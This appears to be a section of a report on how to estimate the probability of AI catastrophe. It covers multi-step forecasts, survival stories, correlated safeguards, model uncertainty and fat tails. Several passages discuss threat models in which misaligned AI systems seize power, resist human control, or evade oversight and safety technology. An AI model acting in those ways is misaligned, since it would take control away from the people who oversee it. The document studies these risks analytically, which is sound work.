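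Yudkowsky uses the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a tiny number. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9 and requires ten stages. The average stage must then have a conditional probability of about 0.99. A cautious person who gives no stage more than 0.8 will get at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Yudkowsky concludes that people should not use the method.

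In *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defends multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that someone frozen after death will one day be revived. Kaufman replies that he made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and could find no significant alternative route to revival. He adds that businesses routinely estimate how many potential customers will complete each step towards a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure. He concedes that it is hard to judge a step as you would if you had really watched several surprising things happen before it.

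Kaufman's argument is stronger, because multiplying conditional probabilities always gives the right answer if the probabilities are right. Without this method, people would also have to guess the final number. But his concession matters for Carlsmith's chain, because to estimate the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine that AI systems have already seized power in ways that did great damage. This would suggest that developers were careless or that the problem was very hard, and either would make a worse outcome more likely. It might also frighten governments into acting. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that estimating AI takeover in stages gives systematically low answers, which is what we would expect if people underestimate how much the early steps raise the probability of later ones and ignore other routes to the same result.

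Pessimists can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Someone who lists ten conditions for survival and gives each a probability of 0.8 will put the chance of survival at 0.11, which is too low if the conditions tend to hold together. Yudkowsky and Soares can't consistently reject Silver's reasoning and accept this. Soares's argument is less vulnerable because it uses only three conditions, but he still needs to judge each one assuming humanity has already met the others.

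*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a version of the fallacy that uses addition. If an event can happen in several mutually exclusive ways, its probability is the sum of theirs, so slightly overestimating each one can produce a large total. If ten such routes to catastrophe each have a true probability of 0.01, the total is 0.10. Someone who gives each route 0.05 gets 0.50, although 0.05 still looks modest. The essay notes that few people do this sum. They more often just say "the case for X is disjunctive", which makes the overestimate harder to notice.

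### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive and find four main ways, any one of which would be enough:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
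- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare the stories to layers of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens only if something passes through all of them. If T, C, A and O stand for the success of the four stories:

P(destruction) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

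"Destruction" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AI governs but leaves people considerable freedom in their personal lives. That world would count as a catastrophe, as the term is used elsewhere in this report, if human control were permanently lost.

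Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for five imaginary forecasters. The middle four columns show the probability that each story succeeds if the previous ones fail.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
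| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.479 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.656 |

Disagreements about individual stories lead to enormous disagreements about destruction. The pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does. The paper mistakenly describes this as the ratio between their chances of survival. Those chances are 34 per cent and 99.99 per cent, so the optimist's is less than three times the pessimist's. The paper also considers someone who gives each story a chance between 5 and 25 per cent, and reports a chance of destruction between roughly 24 and 81 per cent. The lower end should be 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent.

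Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent. They suppose that the chance of one of the two plateaus saving humanity is at most 80 per cent, which leaves at least a 20 per cent chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. Keeping the total risk below 5 per cent then requires at least a 75 per cent chance that alignment or oversight will work. They regard this as a strong commitment, and it is for someone who claims to know nothing about AI. But 75 per cent is not an extreme figure, and an optimist with good evidence that alignment was going well could defend it.

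Cappelen and colleagues also argue against each story. Large investments and steady progress make a technical plateau doubtful, and countries that want the benefits of AI have reasons to stay out of a ban or break it. Powerful AI systems may compete with people for resources or resist human control. On oversight, they argue that every safety method depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that even small risks accumulate over time.

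This last argument depends heavily on the timespan they chose, a few thousand years. Over three thousand years, even a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 95 per cent, so their estimates are not comparable with forecasts for 2070 or 2100. The yearly risk could also fall as safety methods improve. Cappelen and colleagues reply that new capabilities would sometimes get ahead of safety, and that enough of these dangerous periods would eventually prove fatal.

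The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh observes that this method reverses the usual starting point. In most debates, people assume that humanity will survive and ask what could destroy it, whereas here they assume destruction and ask what could prevent it. This is useful for people who have never asked what their optimism relies on. But the starting point is only a way to organise the discussion, so it isn't evidence for either outcome.

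### When safeguards share a cause

The moderate optimist's answer of 0.0625 is correct only if she would still give the last safeguard an even chance of working after the first three had failed. She might not, because one cause could explain all the failures. Alignment may be far harder than anyone expects, for example, or governments and companies may be bad at dealing with the problem.

Suppose there are two kinds of world, and she thinks each equally likely. In a hard world, each safeguard fails with probability 0.9. In an easy world, each fails with probability 0.1. Within either kind of world the failures are independent. Each safeguard still fails half the time overall:

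0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

But the probability that all four fail is:

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.328

This is more than five times 0.0625, even though no single safeguard has become less reliable.

This is because each failure is evidence that the next safeguard will fail too. The first safeguard fails with probability 0.5. Its failure raises the probability of a hard world from 0.5 to 0.9, so the second then fails with probability 0.82. If both fail, the third fails with probability 0.89, and if all three fail, the fourth fails with probability 0.90. Multiplying these four probabilities gives 0.328 again. Someone who uses 0.5 every time ignores the evidence from earlier failures, which is Silver's mistake.

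The same correlation makes survival more likely if survival requires four successes. Each success still has a probability of 0.5, but the probability of all four rises from 0.0625 to 0.328.

| | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe if it requires four failures | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Probability of catastrophe if survival requires four successes | 0.94 | 0.67 |

A shared cause brings the two answers closer together. If the four results always went the same way, both answers would be 0.5, and the distinction between default-success and default-failure would no longer matter. A forecaster who thinks that one unknown, such as the difficulty of alignment, will decide nearly everything should spend more time estimating that unknown than counting steps.

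It also changes the example of the twenty projects. If all of them are in the same world, whether hard or easy, the risk from any one project rises from 0.06 to 0.33, but the risk that at least one of the twenty causes catastrophe falls from 0.72 to 0.50. In a hard world at least one almost certainly will, and in an easy world probably none will.

Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to their four stories are structurally independent. Structural independence doesn't mean that the stories would fail independently, and they acknowledge that some of the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Their formula can handle any degree of dependence because it uses conditional probabilities, but people who fill it in may choose four separate numbers and forget that the probabilities are conditional.

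Success with one safeguard can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a later system that can evade the technology destroys humanity. A failed attempt at one safeguard can also do harm. In *What are the odds*, Grossi (2025) describes an accident that alarms governments into cutting funding for AI research. AI becomes powerful anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people have only outdated methods for overseeing it. He suggests that nuclear power followed a similar course, because accidents discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors.

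### Grossi's calculation

Grossi also tries to estimate the overlap between the four stories. He begins with the moderate optimist's figures and argues that the 50 per cent given to oversight is too high. The best way to supervise powerful AI is probably to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If alignment has already failed, this kind of oversight is unavailable.

He therefore divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives them equal weight. Only the second kind can work after alignment fails, so the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The probability of destruction becomes:

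0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.094

Going from 0.0625 to 0.094 is an increase of 50 per cent, not roughly 33 per cent as Grossi says. He then adds a third kind of oversight, which relies on banning powerful AI and so is unavailable once a ban has failed. With equal weights, oversight now succeeds one time in six, and the probability of destruction is 0.104.

Grossi is right that people should ask what a safeguard depends on before treating it as a separate layer, but the numbers are less convincing. The original 50 per cent was supposed to be the chance that oversight works *if alignment has failed*. Reducing it makes sense only for someone who forgot that condition, because anyone who kept it in mind has already allowed for the loss of AI supervisors and would be counting the same problem twice.

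The size of the correction also depends on how Grossi divides oversight, and he admits that the principle of indifference is controversial. Someone who listed one method that needs aligned AI and four that don't would lower their estimate of the chance of successful oversight only from 50 to 40 per cent. To choose between these figures, we need to know how well each method would work.

### Stories missing from the list

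The philosopher Leonard Dung raises a different problem, which is that humanity might survive in a way Cappelen and colleagues didn't consider. He gives the example of a *multipolar* world, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and none can take control because the others would stop it. In this world, AI has not plateaued, many of the systems may be misaligned, and people may be unable to supervise any of them. No individual has destroyed humanity so far because nobody is powerful enough and it is hard to organise a large group of people who want to. Humanity survives in the multipolar world for much the same reason.

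Adding "any other way of surviving" completes the list but doesn't solve the problem, because it is difficult to estimate the probability of something nobody has described. Grossi shows that the overall risk can depend heavily on this estimate. If the extra item has a 50 per cent chance of saving humanity when everything else fails, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25 to 3.1 per cent. If it contains four separate stories with a 50 per cent chance each, the risk falls to 0.39 per cent. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for any particular number, which leaves open how to decide without one.

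Dung proposes using both the survival method and Carlsmith's method. Leaving out a survival story makes the risk look too high, so the survival method gives an upper bound. Carlsmith's method starts from particular ways AI could cause catastrophe. Leaving some out makes the risk look too low, so this method gives a lower bound. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.04 to a takeover by misaligned AI and 0.02 to destruction through misuse without such a takeover. The lower bound is their sum, 0.06. If the four survival stories give an upper bound of 0.22, the risk should be between 0.06 and 0.22. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate would be wrong.

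This is a useful check, but both bounds assume the estimates for the listed stories are accurate. Someone who is too optimistic about alignment can get an "upper bound" far below the real risk, however many stories are missing.

In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept multipolar survival as a fifth story. Their paper had treated at least one version of it, in which misaligned systems hold one another in check, as an extreme case of oversight. They also agree that their method in principle gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who lists illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons the friend might stay away, though there could be others.

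People can make such a list because they have been to many parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence, so we should be less confident that the list of survival stories is nearly complete. But a missing story makes a big difference only if it has a good chance of working when the others have failed. A fifth story with a 10 per cent chance of working would reduce the moderate optimist's figure only from 6.25 to 5.6 per cent.

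The response also discusses whether having many superintelligent systems would be safer than having one. Suppose, for illustration, that any system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. With one system, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. With many, about 10 per cent would be aligned. If the systems bargained with one another, the aligned ones might obtain 10 per cent of the world's resources and use them to keep people alive. Cappelen and colleagues warn that the systems might fight instead, that a few misaligned ones might be enough to destroy humanity, and that making the aligned systems safe might leave them weaker.

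The model also assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If their developers all use similar methods, the systems may all be aligned or all misaligned. Humanity would then have about a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and having many systems would add little protection.

### The average risk and the typical risk

So far, each forecaster has used a single probability for each step. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Alex Bates accounts for people's uncertainty about those probabilities and arrives at a risk of 1.6 per cent. The method comes from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to examine why people have found no sign of alien civilisations.

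Suppose that catastrophe requires four steps, and that a forecaster thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Unlike in the example with hard and easy worlds, whether one step is likely reveals nothing about the others. There are sixteen equally likely combinations:

| Number of steps with probability 0.9 | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.6561 |
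| 3 | 4 | 0.0729 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.0081 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0009 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The average risk over all sixteen is 0.0625, exactly what the forecaster would get by giving each step a probability of 0.5. This follows from a general rule. If X₁ to X₄ are independent, then:

E[X₁X₂X₃X₄] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × E[X₃] × E[X₄]

Here E stands for the average. Uncertainty about a step therefore doesn't change the average risk as long as the average for that step stays the same. But it does lower the typical risk, with a median of only 0.0081, less than one-seventh of the average. The one combination out of sixteen in which all four steps are likely accounts for about two-thirds of the average.

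Bates summarises the results with the *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, we convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), average the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back into a probability. This method gives much less weight to a few high values than an ordinary average does. In the example it produces about 0.9 per cent instead of 6.25 per cent.

For a decision that depends on the chance of catastrophe, the average is the right figure. The forecaster lives in one of the sixteen combinations and doesn't know which. Her probability of catastrophe is the risk in each combination, weighted by how likely that combination is, which comes to 0.0625. If an insurer sold policies against this catastrophe and charged a premium based on the typical figure of 0.0081, it would expect to lose money, because it would collect far too little to cover the cases where the risk is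 66 per cent. (Assume that someone would survive to make a claim.)

The original question about aliens was whether humanity is alone in the galaxy. Answering it requires the probability that there are no other civilisations, and the average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a good chance that there are none. But with AI, the quantity that Bates's method averages is already the probability we want to know.

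The typical figure can still help people decide what to investigate. If most combinations carry little risk and a few carry a great deal, finding out which kind of world we are in could be very valuable. In the version on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, Bates says the best early way to tell low-risk from high-risk worlds is to ask whether humanity could stop an AI with significant resources from taking over. Bates adds that few people have tried to quantify the answer.

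One reader also complained in the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk* that the main text mostly said "geometric mean" without explaining that it meant a mean of odds. Bates conceded that the effect might not arise for the Future Fund, a grant-maker whose estimates the essay discusses, if its staff were not uncertain by orders of magnitude. This is a significant limitation, because if each step in the example had a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 instead of 0.9 or 0.1, the geometric mean of the risks would be 0.058, hardly different from the average of 0.0625.

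The assumption of independence matters even more. If the same unknown makes all four steps likely or all four unlikely, the example becomes the earlier one with hard and easy worlds. The average risk rises to 32.8 per cent, but there is no typical risk, because the risk is either 66 per cent or one in ten thousand.

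## Allowing for the chance that the argument is mistaken

Averaging over uncertain probabilities, as Bates does, still assumes that the list of steps is right. If the list leaves out something important, or the reasoning behind it contains a mistake, the average may be badly wrong however carefully the forecaster calculates it. *Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether the argument or model that produces a probability is sound. It matters most for extreme figures, because a forecaster who puts catastrophe at 99 per cent has left only 1 per cent for all the ways she could be wrong.

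### A rule for fallible arguments

In 2008, physicists near Geneva were preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Safety studies had found no significant risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what probability of disaster a reader of such a study should accept. They point out that a study can give only the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

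P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe derived from the argument. P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A) is 1 − P(A). P(X | not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. This is the *fallback*, the probability the forecaster would assign without the argument. It need not be zero, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

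Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues imagine a reader who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. Her probability of disaster should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

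They use the rule because arguments turn out to be wrong much more often than events judged almost impossible occur. They cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the true error rate is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

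Even arguments in physics can be mistaken. An influential analysis for an earlier collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about thirty steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of being mistaken, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 per cent, far larger than the estimated risk. The argument was in fact flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected estimate was still tiny, below one in a trillion, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

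Some stated odds of disaster are far smaller than the chance that any argument for them is mistaken. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small can only be the probability of disaster assuming the physics is right.

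Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, also distinguishes the confidence an argument produces from the confidence a person should have after considering that the argument may be flawed. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. The chance of a programming bug, or of an employee accidentally swapping the candidates' names, is much higher than one in a billion. Someone with no other information should therefore choose a probability closer than the model's to the 50 per cent they would have given without it.

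Alexander makes an exception for lotteries. We might be wrong about how a draw with a billion players works, but the mistake is no more likely to favour one player than any other, so each player's chance of winning would still be one in a billion. Someone who is as certain of an AI catastrophe as a ticket holder is of losing needs either an argument that is almost certainly sound or a reason to think catastrophe would be almost as likely if the argument were mistaken.

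### When the argument gives 99 per cent

Ord and colleagues are mainly interested in tiny risks, but they note that the rule is symmetric, so doubts about an argument for an extremely high probability should lower it. Suppose that a forecaster's argument gives catastrophe a probability of 0.99 if someone builds superintelligence, and that she thinks the argument is 80 per cent likely to be sound (both figures are invented). Her overall probability depends on the fallback:

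| Probability of catastrophe if the argument fails | Calculation | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.792 + 0.2 × 0.01 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 | 0.792 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.892 |
| 0.9 | 0.792 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.972 |

If she states a probability of 0.95, her fallback must be at least:

(0.95 − 0.792) / 0.2 = 0.79

She therefore believes catastrophe would be very likely even if her main reasons for expecting it were mistaken. That might be true, but it is a separate claim, and anyone judging her forecast should ask her to defend it.

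She could instead claim that her argument is more reliable. If it is 90 per cent likely to be sound, she needs a fallback of 0.59 to reach 0.95. At 95 per cent she needs only 0.19, and at 96 per cent almost none.

Such high reliability is hard to justify. Ord and colleagues say that a sound argument needs an adequate background theory, a model that applies the theory adequately to the case, and correct calculations. As an example of a bad model, they describe a 1954 American nuclear test whose designers understood the theory but left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a bad theory, since nobody in his day knew that radioactivity was heating the Earth.

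In the case of AI, the theory might be that highly capable agents with almost any goal seek resources, and the model might be that present training methods produce such agents. A forecaster who gives the theory 0.9, the model 0.9 if the theory holds, and the calculation 0.99 gets:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.80

So 80 per cent is not especially harsh. Even 99 per cent for the calculation may be too high, given the arithmetic errors in the paper on survival stories.

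Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 per cent leaves far less room for error. Even if catastrophe is certain when his argument is right and has a probability of 0.5 when it is wrong, his estimate allows at most a one in 5,000 chance that the argument is wrong. The estimated retraction rate for biomedical papers is at least five times that.

Confident optimists face the same difficulty. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less. Suppose their argument is 80 per cent likely to be sound, and the probability of scheming is 10 per cent if the argument is unsound. The overall probability is then about 2 per cent, roughly twenty times their estimate. In the first row of the table, the pessimist's chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by a similar factor, from 1 to 21 per cent.

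### Are surprises mostly bad?

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* defends assigning a high probability to catastrophe even if the model predicting it is wrong. It describes someone whose model gives a 0.99 probability of human extinction, because almost every concrete scenario they find for advanced AI ends that way. This person accepts that the model is almost certainly wrong, but thinks most surprises would make things worse by upsetting plans for controlling the AI.

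Some surprises would make catastrophe less likely. Safety research could go better than expected, or governments could regulate AI more than expected. Several surprises might also combine. For example, regulation might delay advanced AI by ten years, and better methods for examining the inside of AI systems might produce convincing evidence of danger, which would make other scientists more careful. The person in the essay thinks each such scenario is unlikely but gives them a combined probability of about 10 per cent, and so lowers the estimate of catastrophe from 99 to 90 per cent. The writer presents these figures as reasonable, not as a personal estimate.

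This is better than moving a number towards the middle out of general modesty, because it explains what would have to happen for the model to be too pessimistic. But the result depends heavily on the fallback, the probability used if the model is unsound. If "almost certainly wrong" means that the model has only a 5 per cent chance of being sound, the fallback has to be about 0.9 to give an overall probability of 0.9, and the original argument contributes almost nothing. If the model is wrong about details but has an 80 per cent chance of being adequate for predicting whether people survive, the fallback still has to be 0.54 to give the same overall probability.

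The analogy with computer security does not justify such a high fallback by itself. A company has attackers whether or not its engineers understand the system. With AI, the argument might be wrong that there is an adversary at all. If AI systems do not have goals that conflict with ours, our ignorance of how they work will be much less dangerous.

One of the essay's commenters makes a similar point by imagining that people fear someone will build a bomb from a hypothetical chemical. The main doubt is whether anyone can make the chemical and whether it would explode, and a surprise on either question would be good news. Another commenter adds that even very powerful AI might be easy to align.

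The essay also cites people who predicted in February 2020, with about 90 per cent confidence, that covid would be a disaster. They got many details wrong but were right about the outcome. This shows that high confidence can be reasonable despite a lot of ignorance. But they knew a great deal about earlier epidemics and could watch this one spread, so their forecast had support that did not depend on any particular model.

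The opposite view is that the fallback should be close to the historical rate of human extinction, which is zero so far. Someone who has never heard an argument about AI risk has little reason to expect a new technology to kill everyone, and the essay itself says 0.1 per cent would be a reasonable first reaction. On this view, a forecaster whose argument fails should return to roughly that figure.

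This gives an answer to the essay's question of why uncertainty should limit a forecaster to about 80 per cent rather than 1 or 0.1 per cent. When the fallback probability is close to zero, the overall probability can't be much higher than the probability that the argument is sound. If the argument is 80 per cent likely to be sound, the limit is about 80 per cent.

But even if the argument failed, people would still know that developers were trying to build something more capable than humans, which makes past inventions a doubtful reference class. Ord and colleagues consider a related objection, that their rule would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to do that, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. The historical rate is a good fallback for AI only if AI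 would look similarly harmless without the main argument.

### What could settle the fallback?

The argument can fail in several ways, and some would make catastrophe much less likely than others would. A forecaster can list them and estimate the probability of catastrophe in each case. The figures below are invented and are conditional on someone having built superintelligence.

| What the argument got wrong | Share of failures | Probability of catastrophe | Contribution |
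|---|---|---|---|
| AI can't overcome human opposition | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Training usually gives AI safe goals | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| AI is dangerous for reasons the argument missed | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.240 |

The fallback is the sum of the contributions, 0.27, and the forecaster's overall probability is about 0.85. She would have to put nearly every failure in the last row to reach a fallback of 0.79 with these figures, while someone who prefers the historical rate has to put almost none there. The two can then discuss what share of failures belongs in each row, which is more specific than whether surprises are good or bad, though they still have to estimate those shares.

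Further arguments can also support the fallback, each covering some of the cases in which the previous ones fail. Ord and colleagues praise a study of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. Its first argument was that any tiny black holes the collider produced would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, in which case natural collisions in space should already have revealed any danger. If they could lose it, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

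A forecaster could defend a high probability of AI catastrophe in the same way. Suppose she has a second argument with a 50 per cent chance of being sound if the first fails. She puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.6 if only the second argument is sound, and at 0.01 if both fail. Her probability of catastrophe if the first argument fails is then 0.305, and her overall probability is 0.85.

A second argument for catastrophe adds support only if it could still hold when the first is wrong. Many arguments for AI catastrophe rest on the assumption that advanced AI will pursue long-term goals that conflict with human interests. If that assumption is wrong, they all fail, so having five of them is little better than having one. An argument about people deliberately using AI to seize power would add more, because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

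Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether an argument correctly predicts smaller and more common disasters, and asking separate teams to defend and attack it. Both would help show how reliable the argument is. The attacking team could also report what each flaw it finds would imply, which would help with the fallback.

### Doubts about the doubts

The 80 per cent figure is an estimate, so it might be wrong too. Ord and colleagues accept that someone making an argument can allow for mistakes in its parts but can't fully allow for the possibility that the whole argument is flawed. Doing so would take another argument, which might also be flawed.

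Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, pursue this regress mathematically. They argue that every estimate has an error rate, which is itself an estimate with its own error rate. They accept that people have to stop somewhere in practice, but say that anyone who does so should admit the choice is subjective.

In their model, someone estimates the spread of a set of outcomes, and each layer of doubt makes the estimate larger or smaller by a proportion ε, with equal probability. If σ² is the original variance (a measure of spread), then after n layers:

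variance = σ² × (1 + ε²)ⁿ

The variance grows without limit if ε stays the same at every layer, however small it is. But an infinite series of doubts can have a limited effect. If ε starts at 0.2 and each layer's error rate is nine-tenths of the previous one's, the variance never rises above about 1.23σ².

The same is true of the forecaster's 0.99. Suppose her fallback is always 0.01. If she adds a fresh 20 per cent chance of error at every layer, ten layers reduce her probability to about 0.12. This method could lead her to give up almost any belief. If the chance of error instead halves at each layer, from 20 to 10 to 5 per cent and so on, her probability never falls below about 0.65.

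Even this may count some doubts twice. As with the steps in Bates's calculation, being unsure about the argument's reliability changes the forecast only if it changes the average. She should therefore try to include all her doubts in one figure for P(A) and not adjust the forecast for them again.

The argument alone is not enough to calculate P(A). The best outside evidence would be how often similar arguments that well-informed people found equally convincing have turned out to be wrong. There are few clear cases for long arguments about unprecedented technologies, so P(A) is largely a matter of judgement.

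Ord and colleagues apply their rule to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are mistaken and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk from their example rises to about one in ten million. The same test changes the pessimist's estimate only modestly. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that she should lower it from 0.99 to 0.794, it falls to 0.97, though her probability of avoiding catastrophe triples from 1 to 3 per cent.

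### Fat tails

A model can also be roughly right but understate how far outcomes might fall from its predictions. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem in climate change. For example, outcomes might follow a *normal distribution*, or bell curve, whose width nobody knows.

Suppose that a forecaster is 95 per cent sure that the standard deviation, which measures the width, is 1, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is 3 (the figures are invented). The average outcome is 0, and an outcome above 4 would be a disaster. The probability of this is 0.00003 with the narrow curve and 0.091 with the wide one. Overall it is:

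0.95 × 0.00003 + 0.05 × 0.091 = 0.0046

This is about 145 times the probability with the narrow curve. Almost all of it comes from the small chance that the curve is wide, just as most of the risk in Ord and colleagues' example comes from the small chance that the report is wrong.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers people who have to infer the width from a limited number of observations. After they average over all the possible widths, the normal curve becomes a *Student t distribution*. The probability of an outcome y is then proportional to:

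[1 + (y − μ)² / (n × v)]^(−(n + k)/2)

Here μ is the mean, n is the number of observations, v is their variance, and k reflects what people believed about the width beforehand. The curve resembles the normal one near the middle, but it has *fat tails*, so the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly. As the number of observations grows, its "degrees of freedom" increase and the tails become thinner. People rarely get many observations of extreme events, so data do little to rule them out.

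| Probability of an outcome above | Standard normal | Student t with 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.014 |

An outcome above 4 is more than 400 times as likely with the Student t as with the normal curve. This is partly because the Student t is wider overall, but even if we shrink it to the same standard deviation as the normal curve, such an outcome is still about a hundred times as likely.

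Scientists' errors support a choice of about three degrees of freedom. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and found that the disagreements between them fitted Student t curves with about two or three degrees of freedom. If the stated uncertainties were accurate and errors were normal, two measurements would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty about six times in ten million. They differed by that much 2 per cent of the time in medicine and 12 per cent of the time in comparisons between laboratories. Forecasters of superintelligence have less to check against than these scientists, who could check their instruments and were measuring things that exist, so the forecasters have no obvious reason to expect thinner tails.

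Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how much the choice of probability curve can matter. He fits two curves to the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50 per cent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C, but the normal curve gives a seven in ten million chance of at least 10°C, while the fat-tailed one gives 1.4 per cent. He calls such figures little more than conjecture, but someone who chose the normal curve for convenience would have dismissed a risk they couldn't rule out from the evidence.

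Under Weitzman's best-known result, the "dismal theorem", the amount people should pay to avoid such risks can become arbitrarily large if the possible losses have no limit and grow faster than their probabilities shrink. This may justify spending a great deal to prevent a disaster with a probability of 1 per cent, but it isn't a reason to assign the disaster a higher probability.

His argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who treats uncertainty about AI as a reason to ignore the risk, but it doesn't support near-certainty of catastrophe. As the first row of the table shows, if every outcome above −2 were a catastrophe, someone sure of the width would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.977. Uncertainty about the width would lower that to 0.930 and triple the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

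## Checking whether a person's forecasts agree with one another

A forecaster who has allowed for mistakes in her argument may still give probabilities that can't all be right. Credences are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability. Anyone can check this without knowing much about AI or waiting to see what happens. Most people with strong views on AI risk have also said when they expect superintelligence or what they think would follow from it, so there is usually plenty to check.

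### Forecasts made at the same time

The procedure starts with writing down every probability the person has given, along with its date and conditions. Words such as "doom" have to mean the same thing throughout, because someone who means extinction in one answer and loss of control in another may look incoherent without being so. The next step is to look for forecasts that break one of these rules (the figures are invented):

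| Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1. | Catastrophe by 2100: 0.7. No catastrophe by 2100: 0.4. |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer. | "AI kills everyone": 0.3. "AI leaves no human alive": 0.4. |
| A part is no likelier than the whole. | Extinction caused by AI: 0.4. Catastrophe of any kind: 0.3. |
| An event is no likelier by an early date than by a later one. | Catastrophe by 2050: 0.2. Catastrophe by 2100: 0.15. |
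| If two probabilities add up to more than 1, the chance of both events is at least the excess. | Superintelligence by 2100: 0.9. Humans in control until 2100: 0.7. Both: 0.3 (it should be at least 0.6). |
| The probability of a condition, times the forecast given that condition, is the probability of both. | Superintelligence: 0.5. Extinction if it arrives: 0.8. Both: 0.2 (it should be 0.4). |

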